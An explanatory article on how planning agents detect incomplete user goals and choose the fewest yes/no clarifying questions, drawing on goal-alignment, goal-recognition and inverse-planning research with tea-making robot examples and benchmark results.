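# Asking the Fewest Clarifying Questions When a Stated Goal Is Incomplete

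## What is an incomplete goal, and why not simply ask "is that all?"

A goal is incomplete when it leaves out something that the person who set it wants. This is common because people rarely mention everything they care about when they give a task to an agent, which here means any system that acts on someone's behalf, such as a household robot or a bank's chatbot. An agent that follows the instructions literally can achieve the stated goal and still not do what the person wanted. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, study how an agent can find the missing part by questioning the user, and how few questions it needs to ask.

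In one example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a user asks a household robot to make a cup of tea. The shortest way is to use the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user wants good leaves but doesn't say so in the request. The user does give the robot a plan, which is to fetch a ladder, set it beside the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. However, the user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot therefore can't follow the plan, and if it follows only the request, it will serve bad tea.

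Mechergui and Sreedharan present this as a simplified case of the value alignment problem, which is how to ensure that an AI system pursuing its stated objective also serves what its user really wants. They argue that most earlier work focuses on how hard it is to write reward functions, the numerical scores that many AI systems learn to maximise. A user can ask for tea without writing a reward function, but the misunderstanding still occurs because the user is wrong about what the robot can and will do.

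### States, actions and plans

Planning researchers describe the world as a collection of facts, called fluents, each of which is either true or false at a given moment. "The tea is made" and "the ladder stands by the cupboard" are both fluents. A state assigns true or false to every fluent, so five fluents allow 32 states and thirty allow more than a billion.

An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some fluents true and others false. For example, a ladder must be in place before the agent can climb it, and afterwards the agent is within reach of the top shelf and no longer on the floor. A goal is a set of fluents, and any state in which all of them are true counts as success, whatever else is true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to such a state. If every action counts equally, the best plan is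 the shortest. The robot therefore uses the nearest tea leaves, because "the tea is made" is true whichever leaves it uses, and fetching the good ones takes longer.

In this kind of planning each action has one certain outcome, but a real robot sometimes drops what it is carrying. To allow for chance, researchers use a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which an action taken in one state leads to various next states with given probabilities. The agent cannot know in advance which state each action will lead to, so instead of a fixed list of actions it needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. MDPs generally also have rewards and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, use a simple version in which the only reward is a small one for reaching a goal state.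 Because outcomes depend on chance, one policy can produce many different runs. In their sense, a policy is sure to meet an unstated requirement only if every possible run that reaches the goal meets it.

### When a stated goal is misaligned

Mechergui and Sreedharan write G^H for the stated goal and G* for the true goal. G^H contains the facts that the user asked for, and G* contains every fact that the user wants to be true at the end, including those in G^H. In the tea example, G^H contains only the fact that the tea is made, while G* also contains the fact that the leaves are good.

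There are also two descriptions of the situation. The agent's model covers the real starting state and the actions really open to the agent, and the formal work takes it to be correct. The user's model is what the user believes about the same things, ladder-climbing included. Let T(π, I, D) stand for the state that results from carrying out the action sequence π from starting state I, when D describes what actions do, and let the superscript R mark the agent's version of each. The stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if some sequence π exists for which

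T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊇ G^H, but T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊉ G*.

A stated goal is incomplete if the agent could follow at least one plan that delivers everything the user asked for but not everything the user wants. The agent might happen to choose a better plan, but the stated goal doesn't require it to.

A goal can therefore be incomplete without being misaligned. The user also wants the tea to contain water and has not said so, which makes the goal incomplete on this point too. But the omission does no harm if every way the robot can make tea uses water. If the robot had a carton of milk and a loose enough notion of tea, the same request would be misaligned. The danger in a request depends on what the agent can do that the user has not thought of, so a more capable agent can make a harmless omission harmful.

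Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, apply the same definition to language models, with a bank's chatbot in place of the robot. A user asks it to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot meets the stated goal by paying immediately from the user's checking account, but this empties the account and triggers overdraft fees that the user cannot pay.

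The formalism can treat the overdraft, an unwanted side effect, in the same way as the tea, which lacked something the user wanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan represent the absence of the side effect with a fluent ("the account is not overdrawn") and include it in the true goal. If the user cares how the agent does the job, a fluent such as "the robot used the ladder" can record that in the final state. Without such fluents, the definition considers only outcomes. The 2023 preprint of *Goal Alignment* states that it assumes, as a starting point, that the final outcome is what the user cares about.

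### Why people leave things out

People omit from their instructions whatever seems "obvious, unavoidable, or not worth mentioning", as Tulli and colleagues put it. They also forget things. It helps to distinguish between what people forgot, what they thought obvious and what they thought unavoidable, because a question that uncovers one kind of omission can be useless for uncovering another.

There is good evidence that people forget many of their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in a real decision, then to tick the relevant objectives on a master list of about thirty. In one study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. They ticked 14.8 objectives on average and had come up with fewer than half of those by themselves.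 In another study, 35% of students who had already chosen an executive MBA programme had not written down the objective they later ranked first.

The internship students' ratings suggest that the list did not simply put ideas into their heads or lead them to tick anything plausible. On a nine-point scale of importance, they gave the objectives they had missed an average of 6.8, not far below the 7.4 they gave their own, while an invented objective that the researchers slipped in got only 2.9. However, these students were examining their own wishes, not instructing an agent, so the exact proportions may not carry over to a request for tea.

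In other cases, the user knows what they want but leaves out what seems too obvious to say, counting on the listener to know it too. The idea goes back to the philosopher of language Paul Grice. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026), a study of household agents, applies it to the instruction "prepare an apple", which does not specify whether to wash or cut the apple, or where to put it. Leaving out such details works well between people who share a kitchen. It fails with a newcomer, because the answers differ between households and cannbe worked out from a general sense of what people like. The strongest models in the study made almost no errors on one class of tasks when given the preference, but did much worse when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations.

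Users also leave out things they believe to be unavoidable. A user who thinks the only tea in the house is the good tea on the top shelf has no reason to mention quality, because they believe every cup will be a good one. They have not forgotten anything and are not relying on the robot's good sense. This kind of omission interests planning researchers most because it comes directly from the difference between the user's model and the agent's.

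The agent may be unable to tell the three cases apart, because it receives the same short request in each. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow that their tea drinker may have forgotten to mention the leaves or may have overlooked the possibility of bad ones. Sikes and Sreedharan leave open whether the tenant forgot or assumed that the chatbot knew.

### Open questions and pointed ones

The easiest remedy would be to ask "is that all?" This helps a little with forgetting, and how much it helps depends on how the question is worded. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship, then gave them a second chance, with different wordings for different groups. The students listed an average of 6.39 objectives the first time.

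| What the students read before the second attempt | Objectives added, on average | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request to review the list for anything missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| A warning that people usually list less than half, then a request for more | 2.77 | 88% |
| The same warning, then a request for at least nine more | 4.87 | 87% |

The plain request is closest to asking "is that all?", and four in five students added nothing in response. With the warning, more students added objectives, apparently because it persuaded them that they had missed some. But even students who responded well to the stronger prompts recognised many more objectives once they saw the master list.

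Phrasing may also matter when people already have the missing item in mind. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007), a study of 20 American family doctors and 224 patients, the patients wrote down their concerns before the visit. Doctors who then asked whether there was "something else" eliminated 78% of the concerns that would otherwise have gone unmet, whereas asking about "anything else" made no detectable difference. The advantage of "something" over "anything" has not shown up everywhere doctors have tried it, so it is a weak basis for designing an agent.

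Rewording the open question does little to uncover what users believe is unavoidable. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking users whether they are sure they need only the stated goal is bound to fail, because the gap between the stated and the true goal reflects users' beliefs about the task as well as lapses of memory. For example, people asking for tea don't specify that it should contain water, because they don't imagine tea without it. They have forgotten nothing, so when asked whether that is all, they will sincerely say yes. The argument seems right for beliefs about what is unavoidable, although it rests on reasoning and not on an experiment. "Bound to fail" is too strong for open questions in general, given what a simple warning achieved with the students.

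A specific question avoids this difficulty by naming an alternative the user never considered. Mechergui and Sreedharan's version is "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?", which anyone can answer at once. The user only has to recognise a requirement, whereas an open question asks them to recall it, and the students' behaviour with the master list suggests that people are far better at recognising. Tulli and colleagues base their method on the same distinction. They claim only that users know an unstated requirement when they see it, not that users could write them all out beforehand.

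The drawback of pointed questions is that the agent must have a candidate in mind before it can ask. It can draw candidates from the user's intended plan, which in the tea example suggests good leaves but also a ladder that may not matter at all. Each question also covers only one fact, so a long series soon becomes a burden.

### The problem to solve

To reason precisely about such questions, researchers assume an oracle, which answers yes or no about any single fact. If the agent names a fluent, the oracle returns 1 when that fluent belongs to the true goal and 0 when it does not. Tulli and colleagues, whose version names states of an MDP instead of fluents, point out that a real user must be truthful, want the thing in question achieved, and recognise it when the agent brings it up. They also assume that the user always answers correctly, which is a considerable idealisation, though they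 consider it reasonable in most simple scenarios.

The agent must find a plan that is sure to achieve the true goal, or establish that no such plan exists, while asking as few questions as possible. Without the limit on questions, deciding what to ask would be trivial, because the agent could ask about every fact and then plan for whatever the user confirmed. Tulli and colleagues therefore give each question a very high penalty, so that the agent asks only when it has to.

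The agent can ask fewer questions because it doesn't need to learn the whole of the true goal. A plan that achieves more than the user wants is still a good plan if the extras do no harm, and fluents like "not overdrawn" rule out harmful extras. Suppose the robot can get the good leaves without climbing, use water, and leave the ladder where the user expected to see it. It then has no reason to ask which of these the user cares about, because it can deliver them all. The only part of the user's expected outcome it cannot bring about is having used the ladder to get the tea. If the user does not care about that, the robot can go ahead. If the user does care, no plan available to the robot will satisfy them, and further questions about the tea would waste their time.

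## What does the user's plan reveal about what was left unsaid?

A plan that the robot can't carry out still shows what outcome the user expected. In the tea example, the robot can set the ladder beside the cupboard but can't climb it, so simulating the plan in the robot's own model would show only that the plan fails at that point. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead have the agent simulate the plan in the user's model, in which the robot can climb ladders. The simulation starts from the kitchen as the user believes it to be, and each action has the effects the user thinks it has.

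Counting the climb back down, the user's plan has six steps. In the kitchen the user imagines, several facts are true afterwards. The ladder is out of the storeroom, it stands by the cupboard, the robot has used it, the leaves are good and the tea is made. Facts that no step touches, such as "the window is shut", stay as the user believed them to be at the start. All the facts that are true at this point make up the expected end state, or S for short:

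S = T(π^H, I^H, D^H)

Here π^H is the user's plan, and I^H and D^H are the starting state and the actions as the user imagines them. The method also works if the user describes how they would do the job themselves. The agent then simulates the plan in the user's model of their own abilities.

### From the expected end state to a safe plan

If the plan would satisfy the user in the world they imagine, then every fact they want is true in S. The true goal also includes everything the user asked for, so it lies between the stated goal and the expected end state:

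G^H ⊆ G* ⊆ S

Mechergui and Sreedharan call S an "upper bound" on what the true goal can contain, so the agent can disregard every fact that is false in S. Suppose a model of the kitchen has thirty fluents, of which eight are true in S, and the user has stated one of those eight. The user might want any combination of the other seven, so there are still 2^7, or 128, possible true goals.

The agent doesn't need to know which of the 128 is right if it can satisfy them all. Suppose it has a plan π^R of its own for which

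T(π^R, I^R, D^R) ⊇ S.

Since S contains all of G*, the result of π^R must contain it too. To check whether such a plan exists, the agent gives its planner S as the goal. If the planner finds a plan, the agent can carry it out without asking anything, even if the plan's actions are nothing like those the user had in mind. This test alone settled just over half of Mechergui and Sreedharan's benchmark problems.

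Asking fewer questions can mean extra work for the robot. A robot with an arm long enough to reach the top shelf from the floor doesn't need a ladder. If the model has no fluent for whether the robot used the ladder, this robot passes the test, but only by fetching the ladder and standing it beside the cupboard in case the user wants it there. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition of the problem counts only questions, so the wasted trip doesn't count against the robot.

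The robot in the original example fails the test only because it can't use the ladder. But a single fact doesn't always explain a failure. A user who believes there are two lemons in the kitchen may expect lemon in the tea and a lemon left in the bowl. A robot that finds only one lemon can do either but not both. It then needs some idea of which one the user really intended.

### What a detour says about the user's wishes

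When a plan is longer than the stated goal requires, the extra steps probably serve some other wish, because people don't usually do extra work for no reason. If the user knows about the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, their model contains a two-step plan in which they take those leaves and make the tea. Their actual plan has six steps, so the stated goal doesn't account for four of them.

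The idea comes from goal recognition, which tries to infer someone's goal from their actions. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted an optimal plan for it. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, show how this method fails when a walker on a grid takes a roundabout route to one of six destinations. The walk doesn't fit a shortest path to any of them, so the method eliminates all six.

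Their newer method ranks the destinations. For each one, a planner computes the lowest cost of a route that includes the observed moves and the lowest cost of one that doesn't. The less the observed moves add to the cost, the better that destination explains them. After the sixth step, getting to destination A costs about 11.2 with the observed moves and 8.1 without them, a gap of roughly 3.2. For destination C the gap is only 0.8, so C is more likely than A. By the eleventh step the ranking has settled on E, where the walker ends up.

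Mechergui and Sreedharan adapt this to score single facts. The agent already has the user's complete plan, so it asks how much of the plan's length each candidate fact f would explain:

p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β |C(π^H) − C(π*_f)|)

C is the number of steps in a plan, and π*_f is the shortest plan, in the user's model, that achieves both the stated goal and f. The parameter β represents how efficiently the agent expects the user to plan. With β = 1, the results for three of the facts in the tea example are as follows.

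| Candidate fact | Shortest plan for tea plus this fact | Steps | Steps left unexplained | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaves are good | Fetch ladder, set it by the cupboard, climb up, take good leaves, climb down, make tea | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder stands by the cupboard | Fetch ladder, set it by the cupboard, take poor leaves, make tea | 4 | 2 | 0.135 |
| The ladder is out of the storeroom | Fetch ladder, take poor leaves, make tea | 3 | 3 | 0.050 |

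Wanting the ladder by the cupboard would explain why the user wants the robot to fetch it and put it there, but not why the robot should climb it. Each unexplained step divides the weight by about 2.7, so the good leaves outweigh the ladder's position by about seven to one. These weights are relative scores, not probabilities. Dividing each by their total would wrongly assume that only one of the three can be right, when the user may want all of them.

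The weights also depend on β. When β is 0, every fact has a weight of 1 and the plan's length has no influence. When β is 2, the two lower weights fall to 0.018 and 0.002. Mechergui and Sreedharan set β to 1 in their experiments, where a planning program produced the plans instead of a person.

The plan's length can reveal an unstated wish only if the user knowingly took a longer route to satisfy it. If the user thinks the good tea is the only tea in the house, then in their model the six-step plan is the shortest way to make any tea. Adding a fact that this plan already makes true can't lengthen it, so the best plan for every candidate has six steps and every candidate gets a weight of 1. The formula therefore can't reveal a wish the user left out because they thought it would be satisfied anyway. For such omissions, the agent still has the upper bound but no way to tell which candidates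 are more likely.

### Wishes and by-products

Even a visible detour can leave two explanations with equal weight. The shortest plan for making tea and having used the ladder also takes six steps, so using the ladder gets the same weight as the good leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan note this tie in their account of the example. Changing β can't break the tie, because both facts explain the whole detour.

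The plan alone doesn't show whether the user wants only good tea or also cares about the ladder. Most people would guess only the tea, but that guess relies on knowledge of people and tea that isn't in the plan, and it could be wrong. The user may have specified the ladder to stop the robot clambering over the worktop. The only way to find out is to ask. The same difficulty arises whenever a means changes the final state, because the same detour then produces both that change and the intended result.

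Watching more of someone's behaviour doesn't always reveal their goal. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's tests, a person prepared breakfast, lunch or dinner, and an average of 1.47 of the three meals tied for most likely even when the observer had seen every observable action. The top-ranked goal can also be wrong. Suppose a walker on a grid who can't move diagonally has three possible destinations, all further up, and first moves up. The method ranks the destination directly above highest because every shortest path to it begins that way, but moving up is just as sensible for someone heading to either of the others.

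Recent results with language models are similar. Sikes and Sreedharan gave small open-weight models the user's plan and both descriptions of the task, but no answers to questions. The models named the complete true goal in only 1% to 52% of cases, depending on the model and the type of problem, and often added facts the user didn't want.

### Working with probabilities throughout

Some researchers give up the logical guarantee and have the agent act on whatever goals seem probable. They call this inverse planning because the agent reasons backwards from behaviour to the goal that would have produced it. Inverse planning can handle users who plan badly or say little, who are difficult for a method that starts from a complete and satisfactory plan.

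Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) object in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that methods like Ramírez and Geffner's assume people can always reach their goals from where they are. This makes it hard to infer the goal of someone whose own mistake has put it out of reach. In one of their mazes, a player who wants a blue gem uses a key on the nearest door without first collecting the two further keys needed to reach the gem. After that, no plan leads to the gem. Their algorithm assumes that people plan a limited distance ahead, act and then plan again. It therefore treats such a mistake as plausible and still identifies the blue gem as the goal.

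Three quarters of the way through each run, the algorithm ranked the right goal first in 74% of simulated maze problems and 91% of problems in which the player spelled words with blocks. On runs by five human volunteers, the figures were 79% and 73%. The human sample is small, but the results suggest that the method doesn't require people to plan exactly as its model predicts.

A later system, CLIPS, also uses what people say. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) models the user as someone who plans for both parties but mentions only part of the plan. A language model estimates how likely a person with a given plan would be to say what the user said. CLIPS combines this estimate with the user's actions by Bayes' rule, so goals that better predict the user's words and actions become more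 probable. In one puzzle, the user asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS infers this and fetches both.

| Average probability given to the true goal | 30 maze puzzles | 25 household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| From words alone | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| From both (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Human judges averaged 0.67 on the maze puzzles, where a perfect score was impossible because the evidence sometimes fitted several goals equally well. CLIPS could often help without identifying the goal, because it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals. For example, when a user asks it to unlock "the red door" and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems the user might want. As in the no-question test, one course of action serves several possible goals. In the maze puzzles, 97% of the keys and doors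 CLIPS chose were correct.

If CLIPS gives the true goal a probability of 5%, it may choose an action that suits the goals making up the other 95% but doesn't help the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan, by contrast, use probabilities only to decide which question to ask first. If their estimates are poor, the user may have to answer more questions, but the agent doesn't act until its plan covers every candidate goal that the user hasn't ruled out.

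CLIPS doesn't ask questions, which its designers leave for future work. A more recent system, BALI, does ask them. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how BALI uses a language model to suggest possible goals, so nobody has to list them beforehand. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the goal outweighs the disruption of asking, which it treats as greatest just after its previous question. A robot helping with a pasta dinner might fetch the pasta without asking, then ask whether the user wants red or white sauce. BALI also comes without a guarantee, since the user's real goal may not be among the suggestions.

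### What the guarantee depends on

The upper bound holds only if the user's plan would have satisfied them. Someone who likes milk in their tea may forget it when making the request and again when writing the plan. Milk is then absent from S, so the agent never asks about it and may serve black tea after passing the no-question test. This risk seems serious, given that the business students missed more than half of their own objectives. Thinking through the steps may remind people of some things, but they write the plan from the same memory as the request. Writing a plan also takes effort, which the number of questions doesn't measure.

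The agent must also know what the user believes. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that it does, as is common in this line of research. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, argue that this assumption is plausible in structured settings. For example, someone who has worked with an earlier version of a robot will probably expect the new one to behave the same way. An agent could also learn a user's model once and reuse it for many tasks, or for many people with similar beliefs.

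An error in the agent's picture of the user's beliefs is more harmful when it removes a fact from S than when it adds one. An added fact may lead to a needless question or needless work, but a missing fact can make the guarantee fail without warning. Suppose the user believes that the robot always rinses the pot after making tea, and the agent doesn't know this. Then a clean pot never becomes a candidate, and the agent can pass every check and still leave the pot dirty. Tulli and colleagues relax the assumption that the agent's picture is correct by working with a set of possible user models. The agent and the user must also share the same fluents, because no simulation can reveal a wish for good leaves if the model doesn't represent leaf quality.

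The assumption that users plan sensibly matters less for the guarantee, though scoring by cost depends on it. *Planning as Goal Recognition* describes the cost-based approach as "grounded in the assumption of agent rationality" (2026). A user who always fetches the ladder out of habit will seem to have a reason for it. Ramírez and Geffner also admit that they use the lowest-cost plan to approximate all the plans that lead to a goal. If four plans reach a goal at equal lowest cost and only one includes a certain action, that action should have a one-in-four chance of appearing, but their method puts the chance at one in two. These errors can put Mechergui and Sreedharan's questions in a poor order, but they don't change which plans are safe.

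### Unwanted extras and the cost of ruling them out

The no-question test also assumes that whatever the agent's plan adds to S is harmless. In an example from Sikes and colleagues, a user asks a robot to water some plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose, which the user didn't know it could do. Water shatters the hot lamps, and the sparks set the greenhouse on fire.

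Whether the test would catch this depends on how the designer worded the fluents. If the model includes the fact "the lamps are intact", which is true in S, the test rejects the hose plan because the plan makes that fact false. If the model instead includes "the lamps are broken", which is false in S, the test accepts the plan because it only adds to what the user expected. Sikes and colleagues avoid this dependence on wording by comparing the two end states in both directions, so that an unexpected addition counts as much as a missing fact.

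As with the overdraft, Mechergui and Sreedharan's remedy is to add a negated twin, here "the lamps are not broken". This is true in S, so the agent must keep it true unless the user says it doesn't matter. Planning programs can handle such negations easily, but the user may have to answer more questions, because each twin that is true in S is another candidate to ask about.

Suppose the designer of the kitchen with 30 fluents gives every fluent a twin. Exactly one of each pair is true in S, so S grows from 8 facts to 30, and the number of candidates rises from 7 to 29. The test also becomes much harder to pass, because the agent must now reproduce the user's expected end state exactly. It can fail over a minor detail, such as a cupboard door that the user expected to be shut. The designer can keep the list of candidates short by adding twins only for serious harms, but must then think of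 those harms in advance.

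## Which question should come first, and when can the agent stop?

When the agent can't achieve everything in the expected end state, it has to ask the user a question, but not every question helps. For example, a robot that can get the good tea leaves without climbing only needs to ask about the ladder.

Mechergui and Sreedharan give a general procedure for choosing questions and deciding when to stop. The agent starts with its own model, the user's model, the stated goal and the user's plan, and it can ask the user yes-or-no questions about single facts. It also has a planner, a program that either finds a plan for a given goal or shows that none exists.

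### From the first check to the last answer

The agent simulates the user's plan in the user's model to obtain the expected end state S, and then takes these steps:

1. It runs the planner on the stated goal. If no plan exists, it reports this and stops.
2. It runs the planner on the whole of S. If a plan exists, it carries out the plan without asking anything.
3. It lists the facts in S that the user didn't state, with the most valuable question first.
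4. It asks about the first fact on the list and removes that fact.
5. If the user says yes, the agent adds the fact to a set of confirmed facts. It then looks for a plan that achieves the stated goal and all the confirmed facts. If no plan exists, it reports this and stops.
6. If the user says no, the agent forgets the fact. It then looks for a plan that achieves the stated goal, the confirmed facts and everything still on the list. If a plan exists, it carries out the plan and stops.
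7. Otherwise it goes back to step 4.

Step 1 can end the process before the agent asks any questions because the true goal includes the stated one. If the robot can't make tea at all, it can't make the tea the user has in mind. Step 2 is the no-question test.

Mechergui and Sreedharan list three conditions for stopping once the questions have begun. In step 5, the agent checks for the first two, which are that the user wants something it can't achieve at all, or wants several things it can't achieve together with the stated goal. The third, in step 6, is that the agent has a plan covering everything the user has stated or confirmed and everything the agent hasn't asked about. This is the condition that saves questions, because the agent can skip the rest of its list.

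The agent needs to run the planner only once after each answer. A "yes" moves a fact from the list to the confirmed set, but the combined goal in step 6 is still impossible, so the agent doesn't need to repeat that step. A "no" doesn't change the confirmed set, so the agent doesn't need to repeat step 5.

### Why it always reaches an answer

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the method is complete because, at worst, the agent asks about every fact in S, and then it knows the true goal exactly and can check whether a plan exists. Following the steps one by one also shows why the agent can safely stop earlier.

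Write C for the confirmed facts and Q for the facts still on the list. As long as the questions continue, two things are true:

- The agent can achieve G^H ∪ C, the facts it knows the user wants.
- The agent can't achieve G^H ∪ C ∪ Q, the facts the user might want.

Steps 1 and 2 establish, before the first question, that the agent can achieve one of the two sets and can't achieve the other. The agent stops asking as soon as an answer makes either of these false. Each question shortens the list, and once the list is empty the two sets are identical. The agent can't be both able and unable to achieve the same set, so it must stop no later than the last question.

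Both stopping conditions are correct. If the agent stops after a "no", its plan achieves every fact in S except those the user has said they don't need, so it must achieve the true goal. If it stops after a "yes", it can't achieve all the facts it already knows the user wants. The true goal includes those facts, so the agent can't achieve that either.

The reasoning depends on the planner being right. Anyone can check a plan by simulating it, but it's harder to check a report that no plan exists. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes how a planner can support such a report with a certificate that an independent program can verify. Apart from tracking costs, the certificate relies on a property that is true at the start, stays true whatever the agent does, and is false in every goal state. Suppose the goal requires the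 robot to have used a ladder, but the robot has no way to use it. "The robot has not used the ladder" is true at the start and stays true whatever the robot does, so the robot can never reach the goal.

Mechergui and Sreedharan don't require certificates. A planner on a hard problem may run out of time before it finds a plan or rules one out. If the agent treats a timeout as proof that no plan exists, it asks unnecessary questions in step 2 or step 6, or wrongly tells the user that it can't do the job in step 1 or step 5.

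### Putting a value on a question

The agent orders its list by estimating how much each answer would tell it. The value of asking about a fact f is

V_Q(f) = p(f ∈ G*) × V(f ∈ G*) + (1 − p(f ∈ G*)) × V(f ∉ G*)

Here p(f ∈ G*) is the probability that the user wants f, which the agent estimates from the length of the user's plan. V(f ∈ G*) is how certain the agent would be, after a "yes", about whether it can achieve the true goal, and V(f ∉ G*) is how certain it would be after a "no". Certainty of failure counts as much as certainty of success, because the agent can stop asking questions in either case.

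To calculate these certainties exactly, the agent would have to run its planner on every possible true goal. One of Mechergui and Sreedharan's test problems has 69 unstated facts in S, which allow about 590 billion billion possible goals. They therefore estimate only the chance that the true goal is impossible and leave out the chance that one plan is sure to achieve it. They base this estimate on a small group of "blocking facts", F̂, which are the facts in S that the agent can't achieve together.

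After a "yes", the estimated certainty is 1 if the agent can't achieve f. Otherwise it is the product of the probabilities of all the blocking facts, which is the chance that the user wants them all. After a "no", it is the product of the probabilities of the blocking facts other than f. Mechergui and Sreedharan show that these estimates never exceed the true values, provided that whether the user wants one blocking fact doesn't depend on whether they want another. That condition won't always hold. For example, someone who wants a lemon left in the bowl for a guest may be less keen to have lemon in their own tea.

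If f isn't a blocking fact, leaving it out of the product changes nothing, so the value is the same after either answer. Every question about a non-blocking fact therefore gets the same score, however likely the user is to want that fact. The agent can supply the fact anyway and learns nothing useful by asking.

### The tea example by hand

The following calculation applies the formula by hand, without using Mechergui and Sreedharan's program. Ignoring anything the plan doesn't involve, S contains five facts, and the user stated only that the tea is made. The robot can ask about the other four, one about the leaves and three about the ladder. Mechergui and Sreedharan specify that using the ladder is the only blocking fact, so the robot has some other way to get the good leaves, such as a long arm. Let q be the probability that the user wants the robot to have used the ladder.

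| Question about | Certainty after "yes" | Certainty after "no" | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the ladder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any of the other three facts | q | q | q |

In the first row, the value after "no" is 1 because no blocking facts remain, and a product of no numbers is 1 by convention. The ladder question comes first whenever q is less than 1.

The robot first looks for a plan that makes any tea at all, and finds one that uses the poor leaves. It then looks for a plan that achieves all five facts and finds none, so it asks whether the user wants it to have used the ladder. If the user says no, the robot looks for a plan that achieves the other four facts. It can fetch the ladder, set it by the cupboard, reach up for the good leaves and make the tea. It never asks whether the user cares about the leaves or where the ladder ends up, because its plan achieves both facts.

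If the user says yes, the robot reports that it can't do what they want. The procedure ends there, although in practice the user might settle for tea without the climbing. One question is enough in both cases, whereas exhaustive questioning would take four.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's program needed far more questions, with an average of 4.2 and a maximum of 8 over ten runs of the tea example. They don't explain the difference, and Mechergui's master's thesis, also from 2024, repeats both figures without comment. The maximum of 8 shows that their version of the kitchen has at least eight facts to ask about, but the extra facts shouldn't matter if the program asks about the ladder first. Only the answer about the ladder can end the questions in this example, so the ladder question must have come about fourth on average.

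The problem may be the probabilities. The method for estimating them from the user's plan produces only relative weights, and the weight for using the ladder is 1, the highest possible. If the program used these weights directly as probabilities, q would be 1, every question would have the same value and the order would be arbitrary. With eight facts to ask about in arbitrary order, the program would need an average of 4.5 questions to reach the ladder, and never more than eight, which is close to the reported figures. This is only a guess from the numbers, but checking the published code could confirm or rule it out.

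### When several facts stand in the way

When there is more than one blocking fact, the best order of questions depends on why the agent is stuck. Two more cases, worked by hand with invented probabilities, illustrate this. In the first, the user expects lemon in the tea and a lemon left in the bowl, but the kitchen has only one lemon. There is a 0.8 chance that the user really wants lemon in the tea and a 0.3 chance that they want one left in the bowl. In the second, the robot cannot use the ladder and has no other way to reach the good leaves. There is a 0.9 chance that the user wants good leaves and a 0.1 chance that they want the robot to have used the ladder.

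| Case | First question | Value from the formula | Questions needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lemon | Lemon in the tea | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| One lemon | Lemon left in the bowl | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| Top shelf out of reach | Good leaves | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Top shelf out of reach | Using the ladder | 0.91 | 1.9 |

With one lemon, a "no" to either question frees the lemon for the other use, and the robot can go ahead. It should therefore ask first about the fact the user is less likely to want, which is also the one the formula ranks first. With the top shelf out of reach, the robot can stop asking after a "yes" to either question, so it should start with the fact the user is more likely to want. But the formula gives both questions the same value in this case, and a robot that happens to ask about the ladder first will need nearly twice as many questions on average as one that starts with the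 other question.

The formula always ranks facts that the agent can't achieve at all at least as high as any others. Tulli and colleagues prove that starting with such facts is optimal in their version of the problem, where the agent treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely.

The agent also ranks its questions only once, before it asks the first. Suppose the user says they don't need a lemon in the bowl, and as a result, lemon in the tea no longer prevents the agent from stopping. The question about the tea still keeps its high place on the list, so if something else prevents the agent from stopping, it may ask that question next for no benefit. Ranking the remaining questions again after each answer would avoid this but take more computing. These weaknesses only make the agent ask more than it needs to, and can't make it choose an unsafe plan.

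### Results on planning benchmarks

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the procedure on 25 problems from past planning competitions, five from each of five standard domains. In Blocksworld, the agent rearranges stacks of blocks. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aircraft carry them between cities. In Driverlog, trucks also carry packages, but the drivers have to walk to their trucks, as Long and Fox (2011) explain in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*. Rover is a simplified Mars mission in which several vehicles collect data and send it to a lander. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes the fifth domain, Elevators, where passengers may have to change between fast and slow lifts that serve different floors.

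Mechergui and Sreedharan used the goal in the original competition problem as the true goal, and deleted one fact from it at random to create the incomplete stated goal. The agent had the original, correct description of the actions. For the user's model, they randomly deleted some preconditions and some delete effects (facts that an action makes false). The simulated user therefore believed that actions required less, and made fewer facts false, than they really did.

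Each problem was run ten times, and the number of questions asked was compared with the number exhaustive questioning would take, which is one for each unstated fact in S.

| Domain | Problems that needed no question | Average questions asked in the other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 6.4 of 7; 2.6 of 3; 5.9 of 7; 3.8 of 4; 7.3 of 8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 of 23 |
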